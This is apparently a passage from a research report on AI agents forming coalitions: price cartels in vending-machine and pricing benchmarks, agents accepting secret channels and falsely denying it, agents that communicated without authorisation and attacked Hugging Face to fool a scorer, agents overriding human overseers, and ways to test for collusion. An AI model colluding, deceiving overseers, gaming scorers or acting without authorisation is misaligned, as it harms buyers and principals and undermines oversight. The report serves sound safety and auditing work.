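Each seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. If three sellers charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes an average of about 22 cents per bottle the group sells. If one cuts its price to $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it makes 64 cents on nearly every bottle.

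*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. The management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

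Customers gained almost nothing when Sol and Opus 5 both broke their agreement on a minimum price. Their new price was one cent below the minimum and still 64 cents more than the drinks cost, which shows that members of a coalition can break its rules while prices stay high.

According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol, which proposed the floor and broke it first, came out slightly ahead, but other parts of the business, such as haggling with suppliers, also affected the balances.

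### After a change of training

Anthropic's Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the new tests and never took part.

The thirty rejections are more informative than the absence of cartels, because they show that Opus 5.5 considered colluding and decided against it. It played only four Arena games, against two models that did not collude either, so it may have had few willing partners. The comparison can't show which part of the new model's training made the difference.

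Training a model to be more honest in general may not stop it from colluding. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, yet Opus 5 colluded in every game. Opus 5.5 avoided cartels but lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Suppliers and customers can therefore lose out even when agents don't collude.

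Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone, averaging $9,235 against $11,182. Giving up cartels can't explain that gap, because a model on its own has no rivals to collude with. In the Arena, the three models that did not collude finished with about $26,600 between them, against about $17,600 for the July group. A cartel was therefore not necessary for a high score, though the comparison doesn't show that collusion is unprofitable, because the models in the two groups differed.

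### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Competing businesses are likely to use different models, instructions and data. To see how much these differences matter, Keppo and colleagues varied one feature at a time. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each seller saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand.

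| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one larger than the other | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
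| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In preliminary checks, the agents found the competitive and monopoly prices only to within about 5%, so the results of 2% and 3% may reflect competitive pricing.

Differences in patience and information between the agents weakened collusion, as the stability condition predicts, but prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

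The figure for three sellers is high partly because the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers, which leaves more room above it. In the game that Calvano and colleagues used, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and about 54% above it with four. Even so, the coalition did not break up with a third seller, though it took longer to form.

The results with Q-learning programs are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues report that the mixed pairs did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, but Q-learning usually needs far longer than that to settle on a strategy.

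### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested mixtures of models from different companies. Four sellers played Calvano's price game for 200 rounds without communicating, and the researcher ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Four sellers in this market meet the stability condition for holding the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least about 0.56. The table covers the markets where all four sellers used the same model, the pairings without GPT, and the market with one seller from each company.

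| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

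Four Claude sellers charged about 43% more than the competitive price, while four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found for four sellers using another DeepSeek model. Evidently, we can't infer much about prices from the number of sellers unless we also know which model they use.

The four GPT sellers were not colluding by the definition used here. Their prices usually drifted well above the monopoly level, so they lost customers and earned less on average than they would have by competing. Buyers were still worse off than under a monopoly. Similarly, in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit.

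Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Gemini sellers started and settled highest. Pairing them with Claude or DeepSeek sellers produced a higher index than the average of the two models' own markets, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek produced a lower one. After accounting for the number of comparisons, most of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence is strongest for the market with one seller from each company, where half the runs ended near the competitive level.

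GPT sellers made prices less stable. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

### Who raises the price and who collects

When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. In this game, a seller that charges 0.06 less than a rival sells about 27% more. The DeepSeek sellers earned more, by about a quarter of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit.

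In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. But with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded.

The lower-priced seller kept its advantage because its partners rarely retaliated. In the first 30 rounds, a Gemini or Claude seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round about half the time. After round 30, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. High prices in these markets therefore seem to have lasted more because sellers stopped adjusting than because of the threat of a price war. A rival that planned ahead could probably have gained by undercutting them further, as it could against the trained Q-learning programs.

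Reading the agents' notes would not have revealed this. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes, twice as often as Gemini sellers and far more often than Claude sellers, yet they charged less than either. Half the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price and half settled higher, but the agents called both outcomes tacit collusion. A monitor that searched the notes for that phrase would have raised false alarms in the competitive markets.

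Leading a cartel was not rewarding in the June Arena games either. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels and finished behind both its rivals. But Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when it ran a business alone, so its poor result may have had little to do with the cartels.

### What the seller can see

The way an owner connects a model to the market can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. They compared two ways of using a language model to set prices:

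- The model reads the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and names one price in every round.
- The model reads a summary of past results every 25 rounds and assigns a probability to each possible price. A program then draws the prices for the next 25 rounds.

Pairs of agents that used the first method could sustain high prices, while pairs that used the second moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues explain that the full record makes it easy to recognise and keep up a shared high price. With the summaries, an unsuccessful attempt at a high price leads the agent to make high prices less likely. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices.

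Agents using the second method made money against ordinary learning programs by undercutting them. Such programs experiment a lot at first and are slow to lower their prices, so a language model can adapt faster and take their customers. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price.

Agents using different methods could also keep prices high. One agent saw its rival's prices and set a high price. The other couldn't see them, but learned that it earned most by pricing below a certain level. The first agent then briefly lowered its price to win some sales before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Hiding prices from one seller doesn't guarantee competition, because that seller can still learn from its own sales where its rival's price lies.

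Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions can miss what keeps prices high.

### Are undercutters free riders?

A DeepSeek seller that charges slightly less than its Gemini partners is in some ways like a lion that stays behind during a hunt. It benefits from the high price without giving up the sales a seller loses by maintaining it. Its partners tolerate this, much as the leading lionesses kept approaching the loudspeaker when they were with a laggard. The Gemini sellers also still benefit. Their average index with a DeepSeek partner was 0.59, compared with 0 if everyone had charged the competitive price.

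Unlike a free rider among hunters, who saves himself effort, a seller that undercuts its partners takes sales directly from them. How many it takes depends on how customers choose. In the four-seller game the products differ, so many customers stay with a seller that charges slightly more, and the coalition can survive a small price difference for a long time. In the Arena, a single cent could take nearly all the customers. GPT-5.6 Sol's cut to $2.14 therefore betrayed the agreement, and its partners could have lost nearly all their customers by ignoring it.

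Buyers gain from sellers that undercut their rivals. On a scale where 0 is what buyers get at the monopoly price and 1 is what they get at the competitive price, buyers scored −0.19 in all-Gemini markets, 0.32 in markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, and 0.76 in all-DeepSeek markets.

As in the 100-buyer market, a seller that undercuts its partners helps buyers most when those partners respond. In half of the all-DeepSeek markets, a series of one-cent cuts lowered prices to about the competitive level.

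### Agents that suspect a test

The models in Vending-Bench often realise that they are in a simulation, which can make them behave better or worse. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the rules might forbid it, and Andon Labs suspects that it was more worried about penalties than about right and wrong.

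Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. The company speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it would do.

By November a newer model appeared to be familiar with the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also missed wholesale discounts because it placed only small orders. A model that behaves this cautiously in a test may behave differently with real suppliers and competitors.

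The pricing games have a different weakness, because their instructions make the artificial setting obvious, but they do have more runs. An Arena game lasts a simulated year but counts as only one observation of whether a cartel forms, and the comparisons between models rest on four to six games each. Even ten runs can mislead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* paired Gemini with GPT in two batches of ten runs under the same settings. The pairing's profit-gain index was 0.30 below the average of the two models' own markets in the first batch and 0.43 above it in the second.

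Data from real markets could settle some of these questions, but Keppo and colleagues note that companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so little is public. Simulated buyers also respond to prices by a fixed formula, so they don't complain to a regulator, organise a boycott or warn their friends about a shop. In the July games even the sellers' complaints had no effect, so nothing in the games indicated that anyone would enforce the rules.

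## Coalitions against the people who deploy or oversee the agents

When one seller keeps its price high, its rivals benefit automatically. Agents that do separate jobs for the same company usually don't benefit each other in this way. If one agent drafts contracts and another books travel, neither gains anything when the other cheats. *C* is then no higher than *N*, so the joining condition gives no reason to expect a coalition against the company.

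The rewards can link the agents. Suppose a company has one agent write ten pieces of code and another check them, and six of the ten are sound.

| How the company rewards the agents | Checker rejects faulty code | Checker approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Writer gets 1 per approved piece, checker gets 1 per correct verdict | Writer 6, checker 10 | Writer 10, checker 6 |
| Both get 1 per approved piece | 6 each | 10 each |

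Under the first rule, the checker loses 4 by approving faulty code, so it has no reason to help the writer. Under the second, approving everything is best for both agents, and the company ends up with four faulty pieces. The agents don't need to coordinate, because the checker would approve everything if it considered only its own payoff.

A common task or obstacle can also lead agents to cooperate, since one agent's discovery may help all of them. Training can have the same effect, because an agent that has learned to follow other agents' requests may help them even when it gains nothing. A payoff table for the current task won't show this tendency.

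Unlike a buyer, a principal can set the agents' rewards, switch agents off, or replace them. But these powers are useful only if it knows what the agents are doing, so a principal that relies on its agents' reports may be as helpless as a buyer.

### Offers of an unfair advantage

In their four-player games, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered agents a private message channel, on the same terms as the unfair strategic hints mentioned earlier. An agent that accepted either tool chose a partner, who received a separate invitation. The tool worked only if both accepted, and the rules set no penalty for refusing.

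Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B refused every time. Zeng and Rudzicz then kept the tools the same but changed the description.

| Model | Tool | Wording calls it unfair | Neutral wording | Wording raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Channel | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hints | 0% | 49% | 0% |
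| Qwen2.5-72B | Channel | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hints | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Channel | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hints | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Channel | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | Hints | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Both models that had refused the tools accepted them at least some of the time when the offer was worded neutrally, even though it still described access as private and exclusive. Someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the offer unfair, so the neutral wording is probably the more realistic test.

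The original offer also said the channel came from the game's designer, so some agents may have accepted out of obedience. Without that detail, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B never did. The other eight models that had accepted the original offer still accepted at least 96% of the time.

Accepting a tool did not guarantee an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 always refused, so only 3% of the offers to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance.

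The researchers ran full games with four small open-weight models to see how alliances affected the other players. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, allies with a private channel told each other their cards and agreed not to challenge each other. They challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their scores tripled. In Cleanup, players gather apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river, and they can briefly freeze their neighbours. Once an alliance had formed, the other players earned almost nothing.

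These victims were rival players who could act, not a principal. An audit called Colosseum comes closer to a company's situation by giving secret channels to agents that should be cooperating. Zeng and Rudzicz came closer to testing oversight when they told four newer models that an outside evaluator could, or could not, inspect their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the "unfair" hints 68% of the time when the evaluator could not inspect its decisions and 36% when it could. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutrally worded channel when no evaluator was mentioned, and never accepted it when one was, even if the evaluator could not see its choice.

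The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a neutrally worded tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 answers, the agent falsely said no, and in 65 of those cases it also kept the tool. Nearly all the false denials came when the observer could see only the agent's report, not the record. Claude Opus 5 never falsely denied accepting the tool. Sonnet 5 always did when only its report was visible, but it also usually denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so it may not have been specifically hiding collusion. The test covers only agents answering for themselves, not agents covering for each other.

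### Agents that should have worked alone

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a difficult cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later examined what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

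According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to get a pass from the automated scorer anyway. The agents had separate tasks, but a method that worked on any task would help all of them, so they had a reason to work together.

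The agents wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that check. There was no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. A payoff table based on the real scoring rule would have shown no gain from the attack, so an operator using it would have predicted no coalition. The table should use the payoffs the agents expect, because agents act on those.

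The participation condition also seems to fail here. With hundreds of others looking for a method, an agent could have waited and copied whatever they found. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents did not free ride and often helped their peers when doing so didn't particularly benefit their own task. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task.

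Low risk explains part of this. Some agents sought out others that had little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by helping. But low risk doesn't explain why some agents helped when they had nothing to gain. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they thought it would be broadly useful to the group, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined.

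According to OpenAI, other agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The group also had trouble coordinating, and agents sometimes blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

### Training agents to follow other agents

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. It believes the unauthorised communication began when agents applied this training where they should have worked alone. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, OpenAI found that serious cases of such communication became more common as the run went on.

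In one exchange, an agent had stopped because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve anything.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson interprets the attack as "unsanctioned coordination", meaning that agents colluded when they should have acted independently. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training models as subordinates of an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. The more strongly agents defer to each other, the more readily they will drop their own task for one that a group gives them, and the more likely large-scale collusion becomes.

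Anderson sees a milder case in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs, and the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subordinate agents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. In a third incident, a hacking group used Claude agents for espionage. That case is different because people directed the agents.

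Anderson would find the behaviour less worrying if most of it came from training for subordinate roles than if agents had learned to seek one another out as a general strategy for getting results. The evidence can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so the evidence for its role comes mainly from OpenAI's own analysis. A stronger test would compare otherwise identical models with and without this training.

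Selection may also have exaggerated the influence of peers because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Other agents' behaviour may have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do. The test also lacked many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

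OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but Anderson warns that agents that learn to resist other agents may also hold more firmly to their current goals and become harder for people to correct.

### When each agent accepts correction but the group does not

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop or change it. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows why an agent might prefer to be corrigible. The agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always judges correctly, because the human will block a harmful action. If the human is right only 60% of the time, waiting is also worth 2, so the agent no longer has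 a reason to prefer it.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether agents that each choose to wait when alone will still wait when there are several of them. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
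| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting without asking, so it waits. By this test, each system is corrigible on its own. But if one acts without asking, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore Nash equilibria, as in a stag hunt. If each system doubts that the other will wait, they may both bypass their overseers.

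The same thing can happen when both agents answer to one person. In another example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money, and both know that the manager makes mistakes. If the second agent launches without asking and the first waits for the manager, the manager may let only the second campaign run, which is the worst outcome by the first agent's estimate. In this case, the first agent estimates that it loses 0.18 by waiting and 0.10 by launching. The second agent also does better by launching if the first does.

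Here the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to override the manager. Both agents waiting is not an equilibrium because, if the second waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. In that case, an agent that would wait when alone also waits in a group of any size. But a small departure from that sum can change the result. With the level of uncertainty and human error they use, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits when alone. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent has acted, so it acts without asking.

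The agents in these examples are not colluding, and the two cyber-defence systems end up with 3 each when they could have had 6. An overseer can therefore lose control of a group of agents even when they form no coalition against the overseer.

The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, but it analyses narrower cases than Agrawal and colleagues do. Their analysis is also limited, mostly to two agents that choose at the same moment and can't communicate. They note that communication might help agents agree to wait but would also let them mislead each other.

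### Three agents and one program

Anthropic has tested what happens when agents with incompatible instructions can communicate. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, four hours each time.

Copies of the same model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work rather than side with each other. Some shut the others out of the system, and some disguised their own software as a rival's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement.

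Newer models reached a truce more often. Mythos 5 did so in 98% of its runs, though Mythos models often locked out their rivals first. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

This is evidence that AI agents don't naturally unite against the people in charge of them. It is weaker evidence about agents that would gain from uniting. The three agents had no common prize because only one language could win, whereas OpenAI's agents believed a single discovery could help them all.

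Agents can also agree to a truce without involving their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which version performed best. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although that decision belonged to the users.

### Regulators and AI overseers

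There is almost no evidence about coalitions against regulators. None of these experiments includes a regulator, and in the vending-machine games the simulated management never acted on complaints. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, which is a form of oversight, but it can't investigate a company or change the rules.

Agents could benefit from forming a coalition against an overseer. Suppose a regulator inspects any factory that reports much less pollution than the others, and each factory uses an agent to write its reports. If only one agent understates pollution, its factory attracts an inspection. If all of them understate it by the same amount, no factory stands out, and an agent that then reports honestly only makes its own factory look worse. The payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but it is an open question whether agents would find this arrangement without help.

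The overseer may be an AI model too. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

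## Testing a group of agents before it is deployed

To find out whether a particular group of agents will form a coalition, an operator has to run the group in a simulated copy of its market or workplace, because a payoff table can't show this.

### Name the outsider and measure its loss

The operator should record the outsider's loss directly, such as what buyers paid or how much faulty work the company accepted, because each agent's own record can look normal while the outsider loses money. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest bid averages 2/3 if they bid independently but 1/2 if their bids always match, so matching takes away a quarter of the seller's income. Each bidder's own bids follow the same pattern in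 both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that a test that checks one bidder's record at a time will flag such a pair no more often than it flags honest bidders.

A simulation can also change who bears the loss. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested language models in a trading game and a pricing game. In their main trading runs, the market maker followed a fixed pricing rule, so a cartel would have gained at the expense of the market maker, not the investors who trade at random.

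### Compute the two benchmarks

The operator next calculates what the agents would earn and the outsider would lose if each agent acted only for itself, and then if the whole group acted as one. The profit-gain index measures where the agents' actual profits fall between these two benchmarks.

The competitive and monopoly benchmarks change with the number of agents. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate that adding a third seller to Calvano's price game lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raises the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00. A price of 1.47 is therefore competitive with two sellers, but with three it is about a sixth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

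Wrong cost figures distort the benchmarks too. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) suggest that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices. Suppose the sellers in the 100-buyer market charge 14, and an auditor thinks each unit costs them 13 when it costs 10. The auditor would place the price one-seventh of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, when it is really two-fifths of the way.

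Comparing prices with profits can also help testers tell collusion from bad pricing. One small untrained model in Tran and Yu's pricing game charged so much that its price index, which is 1 at the monopoly price, reached 13, yet it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. An auditor might have suspected an extreme cartel from prices alone, but the sellers were just driving customers away.

### Run the agents alone, in pairs and as a group

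Testing one agent alone shows whether it understands the market. If it faces scripted sellers who always charge a high price and doesn't undercut them, the same failure to understand the market may explain its high prices in a group. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

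Tran and Yu found a clear case of spurious coordination. They trained a small model to trade against copies of itself, and in one version of the market the copies earned as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way when it was the only informed trader, so it wasn't coordinating with anyone.

Another check is to multiply every amount of money in the game by ten. This shouldn't affect a sensible strategy, but the price index of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Its high prices evidently depended on the size of the numbers in its instructions.

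Running the agents in pairs shows which of them work together, and running the full group shows whether the coalition holds with more members. Some pairs should consist of agents that did not train together, because Q-learning programs mostly stopped colluding when paired with new partners.

Similar behaviour by two agents is weak evidence that they are colluding. Xu and colleagues had twenty language models bid in simulated auctions and removed the part of each bid that public information could explain. The remainders were slightly correlated between two copies of the same model (0.05) and uncorrelated between different models. But in a real market, where bidders compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, ordinary bidders' bids were often strongly correlated. An auditor there would have to set the threshold for suspicion at a correlation of 0.5 or higher to keep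 false alarms to 5%.

### Open and close the message channels

The operator can then run the same group with and without a private channel, changing nothing else. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Colosseum* with teams of language-model agents that were supposed to cooperate.

The researchers set each team's task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, a formula scores every combination of choices, and the team tries to get the highest score. In the software task, six agents choose jobs such as writing, testing or reviewing code. The team gains points for completing more jobs and more urgent ones, and loses points for costs and for two agents choosing the same job. The other tasks are transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. The agents talk for several rounds before they choose, and the researchers can use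 the formula to calculate what would have happened if some of them had chosen differently.

Let *F*(*x*) be the team's score for a combination of choices *x*. If *x*\* is the best possible combination and *x* is what the agents chose, then

regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

A team that scores 88 when it could have scored 100 has a regret of 12. Teams can score badly through incompetence as well as collusion, so Nakamura and colleagues compare them with teams that work normally and don't collude.

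To see who gained, the researchers calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. They then subtract the average for the coalition's members from the average for the other agents to get the coalition advantage. If the members could each have earned 1 more and the others 3 more, the coalition advantage is 2. A separate language model, the judge, reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

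In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel. Their instructions were otherwise the same, and nobody suggested that they collude. The researchers tested each of 19 models ten times with the channel and ten times without.

| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

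The agents' messages looked more collusive, but the pair did not reliably gain from its choices. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". An earlier version of their study compared six models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed signs of collusion in both messages and choices.
- Kimi K2 Instruct and Kimi K2 Thinking showed them only in messages.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini showed them only in choices.

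In the larger set, bigger models tended to show less collusion in their choices than smaller ones.

Some agents seem to plan collusion and then carry it out badly. Kimi K2 Instruct agents that were told to collude barely benefited from choosing first, although better choices were available. Telling them to deceive the others worked less well than telling them to maximise their joint reward.

Some of the talk may also have been harmless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which would help the whole team. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. The judge's ratings of messages are therefore reasonably reliable, but they can't show that anyone lost anything.

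Individual models may still gain from the channel, even though there was no reliable gain on average. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times with the channel and 50 times without, and its coalition advantage was 2.18 higher with the channel (95% range 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its first result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

An auditor needs a different formula for sellers, because their best joint outcome is the cartel price, so perfect colluders would have no regret under the same one. The auditor should instead set *F* to the buyers' welfare and compare it with its level under competition.

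Agents' written reasoning is not enough to show whether they are colluding. In Lee and Park's pricing games, how accurately the models described their own behaviour was not a reliable sign of how much they colluded.

### Change the number of agents, the mix of models and the horizon

A third seller weakened the coalitions in Lee and Park's games, as the stability condition predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit-gain index fell from 0.98 with two sellers to 0.36 with three, and GPT-5's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. If prices stay as high when agents have a reason to care only about the current round, fear of a price war is probably not keeping prices high. The effect of mixing models is hard to predict, so the operator should test the mix it intends to use.

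The number of prices a simulation allows can also affect the result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let Q-learning programs choose from 200 prices instead of 15, over the same range. Average prices fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 23%. A test that allows only a few prices could therefore exaggerate the danger. But the programs were given no extra training to learn about the added prices, so their prices might have been higher with more practice.

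### Force one agent to break ranks

Tran and Yu make two copies of a running market and force one seller to cut its price in one of them. Both copies use the same random draws, so any later difference should come from the cut. When they ran models on their own servers and forced no cut, the two copies gave the same answers 94% to 98% of the time. With models accessed through OpenAI's online service, the figure was 23% to 45%, so tests with those models need more repetition.

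The value of this test is clearest for a small model trained in two versions, one against a program that copied its last price and the other against a program that often undercut it. Each version was then paired with a copy of itself.

| Trained against | Profit, relative to competition | Rival's response to a 10% price cut | Effect on the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that copies its price | 1.50 times | None | Gains |
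| A program that undercuts it | 1.49 times | Matches the cut in full | Loses |

Both pairs charged twice their costs, so nobody could have told them apart by their prices. The result in the last row varied between training runs. Only four of nine runs produced a pair that punished a 10% price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

This test can mislead in several ways:

- A seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. In this game it follows 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment.
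- A price cut also loses money when prices are already competitive. Frick found that 41% of forced cuts were unprofitable early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level. That is a higher share than later, when some programs had learned to punish.
- Prices can recover without any strategy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers, prices returned exactly to their old level after 70% of forced changes, compared with 99% for trained programs.
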